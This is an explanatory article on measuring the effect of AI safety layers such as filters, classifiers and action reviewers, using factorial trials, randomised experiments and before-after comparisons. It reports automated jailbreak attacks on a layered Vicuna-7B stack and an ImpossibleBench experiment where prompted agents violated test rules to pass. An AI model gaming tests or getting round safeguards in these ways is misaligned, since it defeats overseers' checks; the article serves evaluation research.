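An operator who has no filters and can afford only one should compare 300 with 280. If the operator already has both and wants to save money by removing one, the relevant comparison is 60 with 40, because the protection each filter adds to the other is what the service would lose by removing it.

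Medical researchers usually pool the groups, comparing everyone who received treatment A with everyone who didn't. With groups of equal size, the pooled effect is 180 for the input filter (the average of 300 and 60) and 160 for the output filter, the same as the average credits above. Kahan and colleagues note that the pooled effect is usually not of interest in itself. It is a good substitute for the other effects only if the treatments don't interact, that is, if each has the same effect with or without the other.

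A reanalysis of a trial called MIST2 shows what can go wrong. Patients with an infection around the lungs received the drug DNase, the drug tPA, both or neither. In the pooled analysis, DNase multiplied the odds of referral for surgery by 2.44. In the separate groups, it multiplied them by 3.46 when given alone but by 0.65 when added to tPA. The last estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 4.09), but the pooled figure could badly mislead a doctor whose patients already take tPA.

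Whether filters interact can depend on the choice of measure. If the two filters failed independently, they would let through 25% × 30% of the 400 harmful answers, or 30 a week. The input filter's relative reduction would be 75% with or without the output filter, so the filters would not interact in relative terms. They would interact in absolute terms, because the input filter would prevent 300 answers alone but only 90 when added to the output filter.

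Detecting an interaction as large as a treatment's pooled effect requires about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn that one trial generally can't be designed both to test two treatments efficiently and to measure their interaction. Each added treatment also doubles the number of groups, so six treatments require 64. Offline tests of filters are much easier to run because the same requests can go through every combination. If the filters only block, an evaluator can calculate the result for any combination from a single set of answers, unless attackers adapt to each combination.

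Combining protective measures can add little benefit over using one alone. Luby, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*, randomised 720 clusters of households in rural Bangladesh. In the control group, 5.7% of young children had had diarrhoea in the previous week. The figure was 3.5% with better sanitation, 3.5% with handwashing, 4.9% with chlorinated water and 3.9% with all three. If the relative effects had multiplied, all three together would have cut diarrhoea by about two thirds, but they cut it by 31%. No group received exactly two of the three measures, so the trial can't show the effect of dropping one from the package.

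### Predicting a stack from its parts

Developers may be tempted to test each safeguard separately and calculate how well the whole stack will work. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that see the same inputs. If attacks get past one with probability *p*₁ and the other with probability *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, then:

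success rate against both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For the 400 requests that the unguarded model would answer, *p*₁ is 25%, *p*₂ is 30% and the rate against both is 15%. These rates imply a correlation of 0.38. If the correlation were zero, the rate against both would be 7.5%.

The formula doesn't apply when attackers write different prompts for each safeguard, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards together. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak refusal training, and ran automated attacks using 100 harmful requests, repeating the run three times. A guard classifier alone cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. All seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, so the other six added almost no measurable protection beyond the classifier's.

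They therefore tested those six safeguards without the guard classifier. With only the best one in place, the attack success rate was 65%. They predicted a rate of 47% for all six together, based on the share of requests that had succeeded against every safeguard in separate attacks, but the measured rate was 57%. Adding the other five safeguards thus lowered the rate by about 7 points instead of the predicted 17. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

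False blocks were also more common than the separate tests suggested. In those tests, the seven safeguards stopped a combined 60 of 100 harmless prompts, counting the model's own refusals. The assembled stack stopped 83, probably because two of the safeguards changed the text or instructions that the model received. These results come from one weak model and one stack, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other systems, but the results are a good reason to test the assembled product.

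### What "off" means

In the invented example, a filter that is off lets everything through. Removing a layer is less simple when an earlier layer determines which requests reach it. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway their own group developed to screen what passes between an AI agent and its tools. Its earlier stages send borderline inputs to a classifier. Of 25,000 test prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier, and 97% of those were attacks.

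Switching the classifier off changed 674 decisions if the gateway allowed the borderline inputs, subject to its later checks. It changed 135 decisions if the gateway left those inputs unresolved, since a default rule then blocked nearly all of them. It changed 12 under the gateway's own fallback, which treats them as malicious.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend keeping the classifier in place but forcing it to give the same verdict every time. Switching that verdict from "harmless" to "malicious" changed the gateway's decisions on only 152 prompts, all of them attacks, so no classifier in that position could do better than one that always said "malicious". Using a much stronger classifier there changed only 16 decisions, but putting that stronger classifier in an earlier stage, where it influenced which inputs went forward, changed 1,015.

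Few evaluations give enough detail to show whether they have this problem. In a sample of evaluations covering 19 layered defences, 16 measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating it, but only one fully explained what then happened to the requests the part would have handled.

### Provider refusals and downstream controllers

Logs usually record a block under whichever component stops the request first. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an input filter blocked 698 of 720 harmful prompts, but the model would have refused roughly 188 of those without the filter.

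The same problem arises when a company builds a product on another company's model and adds its own safeguards. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested biology assistants of this kind. If the model provider didn't refuse a request, a separate controller could allow the draft answer, add a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. Mahato counted provider refusals and every controller action except allowing the answer as interventions.

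Mahato defines selectivity as the share of dual-use requests (sensitive ones that could serve good or bad ends) that lead to an intervention, minus the share of matched benign requests that do. Let *P* be 1 if the provider refuses and 0 otherwise, and let *D* be 1 if the controller intervenes on a request that reaches it and 0 otherwise. An intervention by the whole system is then *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*, and selectivity splits exactly into two parts:

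- provider's part = mean of *P* for dual-use requests − mean of *P* for benign requests
- controller's part = mean of (1 − *P*) × *D* for dual-use requests − the same mean for benign requests

The main test paired each of two models with each of three controllers. To pass, a combination had to intervene on no more than 20% of ordinary biology tasks, after allowing for sampling error, and show positive selectivity on 47 matched sets of requests. Two of the six combinations passed, and both used Claude Opus 4.5.

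| Controller | Whole system | Provider's part | Controller's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator based on Gemini | +51.1 points | +55.3 points | −4.3 points |
| Word-matching rules | +55.3 points | +55.3 points | 0.0 points |

The provider itself refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 benign ones, but the final results alone would suggest that both controllers worked well. The Gemini moderator's −4.3 points came from two benign requests for which it returned unusable output, which the study's rules counted as interventions.

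No dual-use request reached the word-matching rules, so the zero doesn't show that they are useless. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model, refused none of the matched requests, so its controllers could contribute. The Gemini moderator added 6.4 points and the word-matching rules added 2.1, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

Both Opus combinations then failed a stricter test, which applied the 20% limit to the benign requests in 104 new matched pairs. The system with the Gemini moderator intervened on 40% of these benign requests, and the one with word-matching rules on 30%. No controller could have met the limit, because the provider alone had refused 30% and a controller can't reverse a provider's refusal. This time, 12 requests that should have been refused reached the controllers. The word-matching rules added 2.9 points by catching three of them, and stopped no additional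 benign requests.

This is a single-author benchmark study, and Mahato calculated the split for the main test after seeing the results. A planned repeat with another provider failed because the model was unavailable. The study counts interventions rather than harmful answers. None of the automated graders was accurate enough to check what information remained in the delivered text.

Mahato describes the split as "accounting over observed actions, not a causal estimate" of what the provider would otherwise have done. The provider acts first, so it gets credit for every request that both components would have stopped, just as the input filter gets 300 and the output filter 40 when the input filter comes first. To calculate the split in the other order, an evaluator would need the drafts Opus would have written if it hadn't refused. Most companies that build on somebody else's model can't get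 those drafts, but they can compare their product with and without the controller. This is enough to decide whether the controller is worth keeping, as long as the provider's refusals stay the same.

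## Randomised trials on live users and agents

The tests described so far use requests that an evaluator has collected. A randomised trial on a live service covers the requests people make, in their real proportions, and what people do after the layer blocks them.

These reactions can change the result considerably. The filter on the invented chat service stops 340 of 400 harmful answers a week. Suppose users reword their request after half of those blocks, and half of the reworded requests succeed. Users then get 85 harmful answers after all, so the filter prevents 255 a week, which is 64% of the 400 instead of 85%. A test with a fixed list of prompts would still give 85%.

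Users may also move to other platforms. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a trial with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, 2 million of whom got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. Those 2 million saw 27% fewer toxic posts but also used the platform 35% less. The users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand cut their viewing most, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. An operator that measured only its own service would count all of these users' reduced exposure as harm prevented.

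### What to randomise and what to count

Randomising each request separately gives the most precise estimate from a given amount of traffic, but it overstates the filter's benefit when blocked users try again. If they keep resending the same request, each of them will eventually land in the unguarded arm and get a harmful answer. The filter would appear to prevent all of these answers, even though every user got one. Randomising whole conversations has the same weakness, because a blocked user can start a new one. For a chat service, it is usually better to randomise by user. Randomising by organisation is better still if colleagues share accounts or ways of getting past the filter, but there are fewer organisations to randomise.

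*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of likely errors. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians in Kenya instead of individual patients, because clinicians couldn't realistically switch between working with and without the tool. With so few clinicians, chance can leave the arms quite different. At one clinic, clinicians in the control arm saw 24 patients and those with the tool saw 329. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool's arm and 2.0% in the control arm, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

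Clinicians in both arms also worked side by side and could exchange advice, and a configuration error temporarily gave some of the control group access to the tool. Such spillover makes the arms more alike and usually shrinks the measured effect. On a chat service, a user in the guarded arm might open a second account that is randomly assigned to the unguarded arm, or get a harmful answer from a friend in the unguarded arm.

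The analysis should keep all users in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even if the filter timed out or they stopped using the service. Trial statisticians call this intention-to-treat. The outcome should be harmful answers per assigned user, since the layer may change how many requests people make. In Kalra's trial, users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen it. Only the 20% figure compares the groups as randomised, because the 18% figure depends on which posts people viewed, and the random feed had changed that.

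The operator also has to look for harmful answers in the same way in both arms. Suppose reviewers check only the requests that the filter flags. They would find the answers that the filter could have stopped in the unguarded arm, and none in the guarded arm. They would overlook the answers that the filter misses in both arms, so the filter would appear to prevent 100% of the harm. An independent, blinded assessment avoids this. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, OpenAI-funded trial of AI Consult in which 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

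### How many requests a trial needs

Let *p*₀ be the share of all requests that end in a harmful answer without the layer and *p*₁ the share with it. The usual approximation for the size of a trial is:

requests per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a test at the 5% significance level an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two arms produce 400 and 60 harmful answers per million requests, the trial needs about 31,000 requests per arm, or ten hours of traffic for both arms together.

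A trial of that size would produce only about 12 harmful answers in the unguarded arm and 2 in the guarded one. That is normally enough to show that the filter has some effect, but the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction would run from about 26% to 96%. A full week of traffic, split evenly between the arms, would narrow it to roughly 78% to 90%.

These figures assume that harmful answers occur independently. If each person who gets a harmful answer gets five of them, the 12 harmful answers come from two or three people, and the trial needs about five times as many requests, or 156,000 per arm.

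Finding the harmful answers may be harder than collecting the requests. Suppose a week-long trial has 500,000 requests per arm, with 200 truly harmful answers in one arm and 30 in the other. A grader with a false-positive rate of 2% would wrongly flag about 10,000 answers in each arm. Chance variation in these false positives would nearly hide the difference between the arms, so people would have to check the flagged answers.

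Comparing two good filters takes far more data. The operator would need about 2.7 million requests per arm to distinguish the present filter, which allows 60 harmful answers per million requests, from a cheaper one that allows 80. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains that detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users. A single experiment at Bing, Google or LinkedIn commonly includes over a million users. Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients, and later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000.

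Automated traffic also complicates these trials. Kohavi and colleagues report that bots produce over half of Bing's traffic in the United States, and recommend removing bot traffic from the analysis. But attackers often use automation too, so a safety trial that removed all bots might remove much of the misuse it was meant to measure. The operator should choose a rule for handling bots in advance and apply it equally to both arms.

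### Two trials of content filters on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network that neighbours join under their real names and addresses. Each trial split 100,000 users evenly between a filter and no filter. The filters hid other members' offensive posts and comments, so the setting differs from a chat service, but safeguards are rarely randomised on this scale. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a two-week field study of a browser extension that warns people about worrying chatbot behaviour, had only 45 participants.

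The first Nextdoor trial began in the United States in August 2022 and enrolled users in five waves. The filter hid a comment if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Users entered the trial when they opened a discussion that contained such a comment. Users in the filtered group could switch the filter off but rarely did. The table gives the average number of offensive comments each user viewed.

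| | 30 days before | 30 days after |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.251 | 2.354 |
| Filter | 2.294 | 2.070 |

These four numbers allow three estimates of the reduction:

- Before and after, filtered group only: (2.294 − 2.070) / 2.294 = 9.8%
- Filtered against unfiltered, after the start: (2.354 − 2.070) / 2.354 = 12.1%
- Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the unfiltered group's change from the filtered group's: (0.224 + 0.103) / (2.294 + 0.103) = 13.6%

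The first estimate is too low because views rose by 4.6% among users without the filter, and would presumably have risen in the other group too without it. The second does not adjust for the filtered group's slightly higher starting point. Nextdoor assigned the groups at random, so that difference was due to chance, and the second and third estimates are both fair.

Grüning and Katsaros report the reduction as 12%. They think it was small because members often saw a comment before anyone reported it. They found no significant effect on the other 11 measures, including visits, posts and comments viewed, and offensive content created. A sceptic could say that a 12% cut was too weak to change anybody's behaviour.

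The second trial removed most of that doubt. From November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google, to score English-language posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. Nextdoor hid everything that scored 0.70 or more from the filtered group's newsfeed and suppressed notifications about offensive posts. Over 60 days, the filtered group saw 95% fewer offensive posts and about 70% fewer offensive comments than the control group. Of 13 other measures, only the average toxicity of the comments people viewed differed significantly between the groups. It fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without, a difference that would not be significant after the strictest correction for testing 13 measures.

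The null results are more convincing for visits than for offensive comments. For visits in the first trial, the published means and standard deviations rule out a rise of much more than 3% or a fall of more than 1%. Offensive comments were so rare that the same calculation for the second trial can't rule out a rise or fall of about a third, so the trials don't exclude a useful fall in offensive writing.

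Grüning and Katsaros also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. Most favoured no effect, but the calculations used random samples of only 1,000 users. In the second trial, this method favoured no effect even on views of offensive comments, though the filter had cut those views by 70%. It therefore adds little support for the other null results.

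One likely reason behaviour changed so little is that Nextdoor didn't tell users it had hidden their posts. Grüning and Katsaros point to an earlier Facebook study in which deleting comments and telling the people who wrote them led to fewer similar comments later, but hiding comments without notice did not. A refusal from a chat filter is much more noticeable, so its users may well react more than Nextdoor's did.

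### Randomising each decision of an agent

An agent may make dozens of decisions during one task, and a safety layer could review any of them. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomise whether each decision is reviewed, instead of randomising once per task. They borrow the design from micro-randomised trials, which health researchers use to test repeated interventions. In two of their three experiments, each action the agent proposes has an even chance of being reviewed by a stronger model or carried out directly.

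Let *H* be everything observed up to a decision, including earlier reviews, and let *Y* be the outcome of the whole task. Let *π* be a rule for when to review later decisions. *Y*(1; *π*) is the outcome if the layer reviews the present decision and then follows *π*, and *Y*(0; *π*) is the outcome if it skips the present decision and then follows *π*. The effect of one review, which statisticians call a blip, is:

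*b*(*H*; *π*) = expected value of *Y*(1; *π*) − *Y*(0; *π*), given *H*

Sawarni and colleagues average this over a group of similar decisions, *G*, such as all proposals to cancel an order. They define three effects:

| Effect | Symbol | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomised continuation | *τ*(*G*; *g*) | Reviewing or skipping one decision in *G*, while coin tosses (*g*) settle the later ones |
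| Blip with no-treatment continuation | *τ*(*G*; 0) | Reviewing or skipping one decision in *G*, with no later reviews |
| Policy gain | *Δ*(*G*) = *V*(*π*_G) − *V*(*π*₀) | Reviewing every decision in *G* and no others, or never reviewing; *V* is the expected outcome under a rule |

Suppose an agent edits a file twice, and a review of either edit would fix the same fatal mistake. Reviewing the first edit raises the success rate by 100 percentage points if nobody reviews the second. The gain is only 50 points if a coin toss decides whether the second is reviewed, because half the time that review would have fixed the mistake anyway. Reviewing both edits also gains 100 points, not 200, so an evaluator can't calculate the value of a review policy by adding up the effects of single reviews.

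The first effect is the easiest to estimate. For each decision, let *A* be 1 if the layer reviewed it and 0 if not, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be a statistical model's predictions of the outcome with and without the review. The score for that decision is:

*m*₁ − *m*₀ + 2*A*(*Y* − *m*₁) − 2(1 − *A*)(*Y* − *m*₀)

The average score over *G* estimates the effect. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the experimenters know the chance of a review was exactly one half. The factor of 2 is 1 divided by that chance.

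The other two effects are harder to estimate because few runs follow the rule in question. When ten decisions remain, only about 1 run in 1,024 has no further review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume a particular form for how the effect of a review depends on the history, and their estimates of these two effects can be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

The first test used τ-bench Retail, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop. GPT-6 Luna reviewed the agent's actions and could approve them, replace them or suggest a question for the customer. When GPT-5 nano was the agent, reviewing its lookups and reviewing its changes to records both raised task success. The gains were clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was the agent, reviewing lookups had close to zero effect on average, although reviewing requests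 for account details helped.

To check the modelled estimates, Sawarni and colleagues also ran each of nine review policies 456 times. For all nine, the direct results and the estimates from the 2,280 randomised runs were both positive, and their confidence intervals overlapped. An operator could therefore use one set of randomised runs to compare many policies, at least when the assumptions hold as well as they did here.

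The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, has agents use 33 tools on a simulated phone. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing actions that involved time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to one tool, which converts dates into timestamps, raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The analysis covered 49 overlapping groups, so a few intervals could exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming promising targets in a separate trial.

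The third experiment randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. In ImpossibleBench, an agent must write code that passes a set of tests without altering them, but some of the tests contradict each other. After each of its first five failed attempts, Qwen3.5 Flash got either a neutral note or one encouraging it to cheat. The note encouraging cheating raised the rate of rule violations by 9.4 percentage points after the fifth failure (2.9 to 15.9) and 3.3 points after the first (0.6 to 6.1). It raised the rate by 5.7 points (2.3 to 9.2) when the code already passed at least 80% of the tests, but by only 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when it passed fewer than half. The evidence is stronger for the difference by share of tests passed than for the difference by number of failures. It suggests that an operator with a limited budget for reviews should concentrate on agents that have almost finished.

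This third experiment measured a safety violation, while the other two measured how well the agent did its job. All three used fairly small models on benchmarks that may be easy for stronger models, and none involved real users.

### Withholding a safeguard

Doctors may randomise patients when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Once a safety layer has done well in offline tests, a trial of it may no longer meet this condition. The people at risk may also be outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as the victims of a fraud a user planned with the model's help. Leaving half of the invented service unguarded for a week would lead to 170 more harmful answers than guarding all of it.

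If a layer only blocks, the operator can measure much of its effect without sending users the answers to blocked requests. It can have the model answer a random sample of those requests on a closed system, then grade the answers and delete them. On the invented service, this would show that about 340 of the 5,845 weekly blocks stopped a harmful answer. A live arm without the layer is therefore needed mainly to study how users react. Such an arm seems defensible for offensive language, where one failure does limited damage, but not for help with weapons.

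Trials differ widely in how they handle consent. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from clinicians and patients, while Kalra relied on the platform's terms of service. Yale University's ethics board approved the two Nextdoor studies in May 2023 and October 2024, months after the experiments began, presumably because it was reviewing the analysis of data Nextdoor had already collected.

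A trial with an unguarded arm also needs a stopping rule, which the operator should fix in advance. If both arms were equally risky, the chance that the first ten harmful answers all came from the unguarded arm would be 1 in 1,024, so it would be reasonable to stop after such a run. Checking repeatedly at the ordinary 5% level is a poor rule, because five checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. According to Kohavi and colleagues, large technology companies can automatically end a damaging experiment within minutes, but they rely on measures such as clicks and crashes. Harmful answers take longer to find because they have to be graded, which limits how quickly a stopping rule can work.

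### Staggered rollouts and borderline cases

In a staggered rollout, the operator gives users the layer in random order until everyone has it, and those still waiting form the control arm. If the operator had to introduce the layer gradually anyway, randomising the order adds no further risk. The evaluator should compare users with and without the layer in the same week, because attacks may change during the rollout. Once everyone has the layer, no control arm remains for measuring long-term effects. Technology companies often keep a small holdout group without a new feature for this reason, but a holdout from a safety layer raises the same ethical objection as any other arm without the layer.

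Many rollouts begin with a small share of traffic, a practice called canary deployment. On the invented service, 1% of traffic is 10,000 requests a week. The filter would wrongly block about 50 of them, so the operator would soon notice if it blocked too much. But without the filter, only about 4 of the 10,000 would lead to a harmful answer, too few to show that the filter prevents harm.

The operator can also randomise only borderline cases, always blocking requests with a high risk score and always allowing those with a low one. This is easier to justify because nobody knows whether blocking the borderline requests is worthwhile. Suppose 2,000 of the weekly blocks are borderline and 40 of them stop a harmful answer. Allowing a random half of the 2,000 would let through about 20 harmful answers a week, and the trial would show whether preventing 40 harmful answers justifies 2,000 blocks.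 It would provide no estimate for the 300 harmful answers that the filter stops by blocking high-risk requests.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a layer scores live traffic but doesn't act on it. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step in deploying a new classifier. Shadow mode is good for finding false blocks. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a monitor for a working AI agent raised false alarms on its first shadow run because its rule flagged a repeated star-rating field as fabricated text. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms for the next 26 days. By the rule of three, it could still raise one on as many as 11% of days. The 26 days without alarms also don't show whether the monitor would catch a real failure.

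Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate for its production classifiers also comes from shadow mode. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 and counted the requests it would have refused. They had to measure its resistance to attack separately, by red-teaming.

An operator can learn more from shadow mode by grading the answers to flagged requests. On the invented service, graders would find the 340 harmful answers that the filter could have stopped. But users would have received those answers. If the service has no other filter, shadow mode in effect puts every user in the unguarded arm, where they would get nearly 1,500 harmful answers in 26 days. The risk is much smaller if an existing layer stays active while the new one runs in shadow mode.

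Shadow mode can't show how people respond to a layer, such as by rewording blocked requests, leaving the service or learning what triggers the filter, because they never encounter it. Korom and colleagues measured how clinicians responded to AI Consult by running it silently for the control group while the other clinicians saw its alerts. In the first month, both groups left serious warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, which suggests that clinicians often missed or ignored the alerts. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After improvements to the software and coaching for the clinicians, the share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the control group. Treatment errors were then 12.7% lower with the tool. Clinicians who saw the alerts also learned to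 avoid some mistakes before an alert appeared, and the share of their visits that began with a serious warning fell from 45% to 35%.

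## Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Most operators don't keep a control arm. They switch a new layer on for everyone, then compare the harm rates before and after the launch. This comparison is accurate only if the harm rate would have stayed the same without the layer. It can overstate or understate the layer's effect, and in the first Nextdoor trial it understated the effect of the filter.

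### Seven threats and their signs

| Threat | What happens | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous changes | The operator also retrains the model, adds a paywall or bans accounts | Other changes dated between the two measurements |
| Existing trend | Harm was already rising or falling | A slope in the weeks before the launch |
| Launch at a peak | The operator acts because harm is unusually high | A steep rise just before the launch, about as large as the fall after it |
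| Changed definitions or graders | Reviewers start counting different things as harmful | Old answers get different scores when somebody regrades them |
| Changed users | Some people leave or lose access | A different mix of accounts, countries or topics |
| Displacement | People move to another product or channel | A rise elsewhere at about the same time |
| Regression to the mean | The evaluator picks test cases because they failed | The unchanged system also improves on a retest |

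An existing trend is easy to miss when an operator publishes only one average from before the launch and one from after. Suppose harmful answers on the invented chat service were already falling by 5% a week, perhaps because fewer people were using a popular jailbreak. Even if the filter had no effect, the average for the eight weeks after the launch would be 34% below the average for the eight weeks before.

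Operators probably launch many AI safety layers when harm is at a peak, because a scandal often prompts them to act. Similarly, people with fluctuating symptoms tend to seek treatment, and so enter studies, when they feel worst, as *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* explains. Their average severity rises before they enrol and falls back by the same amount afterwards, as long as the fluctuations keep the same size and frequency. The paper uses severity three months before enrolment as the truer baseline. Someone evaluating a safety layer could likewise take the baseline from before the surge in harm that led to it.

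Changes in measurement can be just as misleading. Operators often look for bad responses only in conversations that a detector has flagged. Suppose the model responds badly in 20% of real crises and in 2% of the harmless conversations that the detector flags by mistake. If 80% of flagged conversations are real crises, the measured rate of bad responses is 16.4%. If the operator makes the detector more sensitive and only 30% of flagged conversations are real crises, the measured rate drops to 7.4%, an apparent improvement of 55% even though the model hasn't changed.

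A before-and-after comparison can detect displacement only if it also measures the other places where the harmful activity might move. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other websites after MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images a week earlier. The study estimated the expected activity on each website from a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections. The deepfake section of one site, called Website A in the paper, got 737 more posts a week than expected. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, got 3,294 more, and 86% of a sample of 1,000 threads there asked for fake sexual images of somebody. A count of posts on MrDeepfakes alone would have fallen to zero and missed these increases.

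Displacement may not explain the whole increase, though. Earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 a week over its seven years, far fewer than the increase on Website A alone. Website A's activity also started to rise in mid-March, weeks before the vote and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law, or that a British enforcement deadline in March contributed. The 4chan result is statistically weak because it compared only ten boards, and the request board would have ranked first by chance one time in ten. The study is good evidence that the closure and the bill didn't suppress deepfakes overall, but weaker evidence of how many posts moved to other sites.

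### Regression to the mean

The statistician Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. Extreme measurements are usually partly due to chance, and the chance part is unlikely to be as extreme the second time. *Implementation Science Workshop* gives the example of patients who use the most health care in one year, who will probably use less the next year even if nobody helps them. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, such a change is easy to mistake for a programme's effect.

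Language models produce the same effect because each response is one sample from a range of possible responses (*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, 2026). A prompt that fails once may therefore pass later.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts, and a model fails 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the other half. The evaluator runs each prompt once, keeps the ones that fail as a "hard" test set, and runs the same model on that set again.

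| | Prompts | Fail the first run and are kept | Fail the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually fail (90%) | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Rarely fail (10%) | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 410 |

The failure rate on the test set falls from 100% to 82% in the second run, with no change to the model. The 500 discarded prompts, which all passed the first time, would now fail 18% of the time. Across all 1,000 prompts, the failure rate is 50% in both runs.

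The illusion is larger when failures are rarer. If every prompt failed 10% of the time, the evaluator would keep about 100 prompts and about 10 of those would fail again, which would look like a 90% reduction.

Running the old model again on the chosen prompts solves this problem. Its new score would be 82%, and the evaluator could compare the updated model with that figure instead of 100%. But the selection can still favour the new model. Suppose two equally safe models each always fail on a fixed 10% of prompts, and the two sets of prompts are independent. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model will fail every prompt however often it runs, while the new one will fail about 10% of them and so appear to fail 90% less often. A test built from the new model's failures would favour the old one by the same amount.

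*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs of this in tests of language understanding. The researchers used one model to filter the questions, then ranked other models on the remaining ones. The rankings changed depending on which model did the filtering, and the filtered sets could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as that model. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing prompts without looking at either model's results, or by taking equal numbers of failures from both.

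### OpenAI's update on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. The update mainly changed the model's training instead of adding a layer around it, but developers often evaluate new layers this way too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates of the reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. The percentages in the automated column are based on the paper's compliance scores, so a rise in compliance from 27% to 92%, for example, means non-compliance fell from 73% to 8%.

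| | Automated tests | Production traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o, an older model |
| Mental health (psychosis, mania) | 89% (compliance 27% to 92%) | 65% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (compliance 77% to 91%) | 65% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% (compliance 50% to 97%) | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) |

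All nine figures show an improvement, and the three methods have different weaknesses, so the update very likely improved the model's responses. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the automated tests "were built around cases" that OpenAI's existing models didn't yet handle ideally, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance didn't exist when the August model launched, so OpenAI ran that model on them later. This should remove most of the ordinary regression to the mean, because the August scores don't come from the runs that led OpenAI to pick the cases. But any different model would still tend to do better on the cases, to the extent that they reflect weaknesses specific to the August model. OpenAI later added that the test conversations are typically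 very long and already contain bad responses from past models.

Other results in the addendum suggest that selection isn't the main explanation. OpenAI also built its tests for other kinds of disallowed content around difficult cases, but the update reduced failures by only 15% for threatening harassment and 5% for threatening hate, and slightly increased them for extremism. If choosing hard cases were enough to produce a 90% improvement, these scores should have improved more. The comparison is imperfect because those tests were older and may have contained more failures by earlier models.

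The scores changed sixteen days later, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new results for the same two models on tests with the same names. The table shows the share of responses that failed, using more precise scores than those in OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | August to October model, as published on 27 October | August to October model, as published on 12 November |
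|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4% (down 90%) | 74.9% to 5.6% (down 93%) |
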